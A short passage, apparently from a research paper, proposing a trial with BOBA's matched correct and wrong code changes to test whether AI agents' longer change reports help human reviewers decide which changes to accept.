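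None of these four experiments measured whether an agent's report on a finished change helped reviewers make better decisions about accepting it. BOBA's matched pairs of correct and wrong code would suit such a trial. Half the reviewers could see the usual summary and half the longer report, with the same time limit. The researchers would have to count both the wrong changes that reviewers accepted and the correct ones they rejected, because a long list of doubts might make reviewers reject more changes of both kinds.
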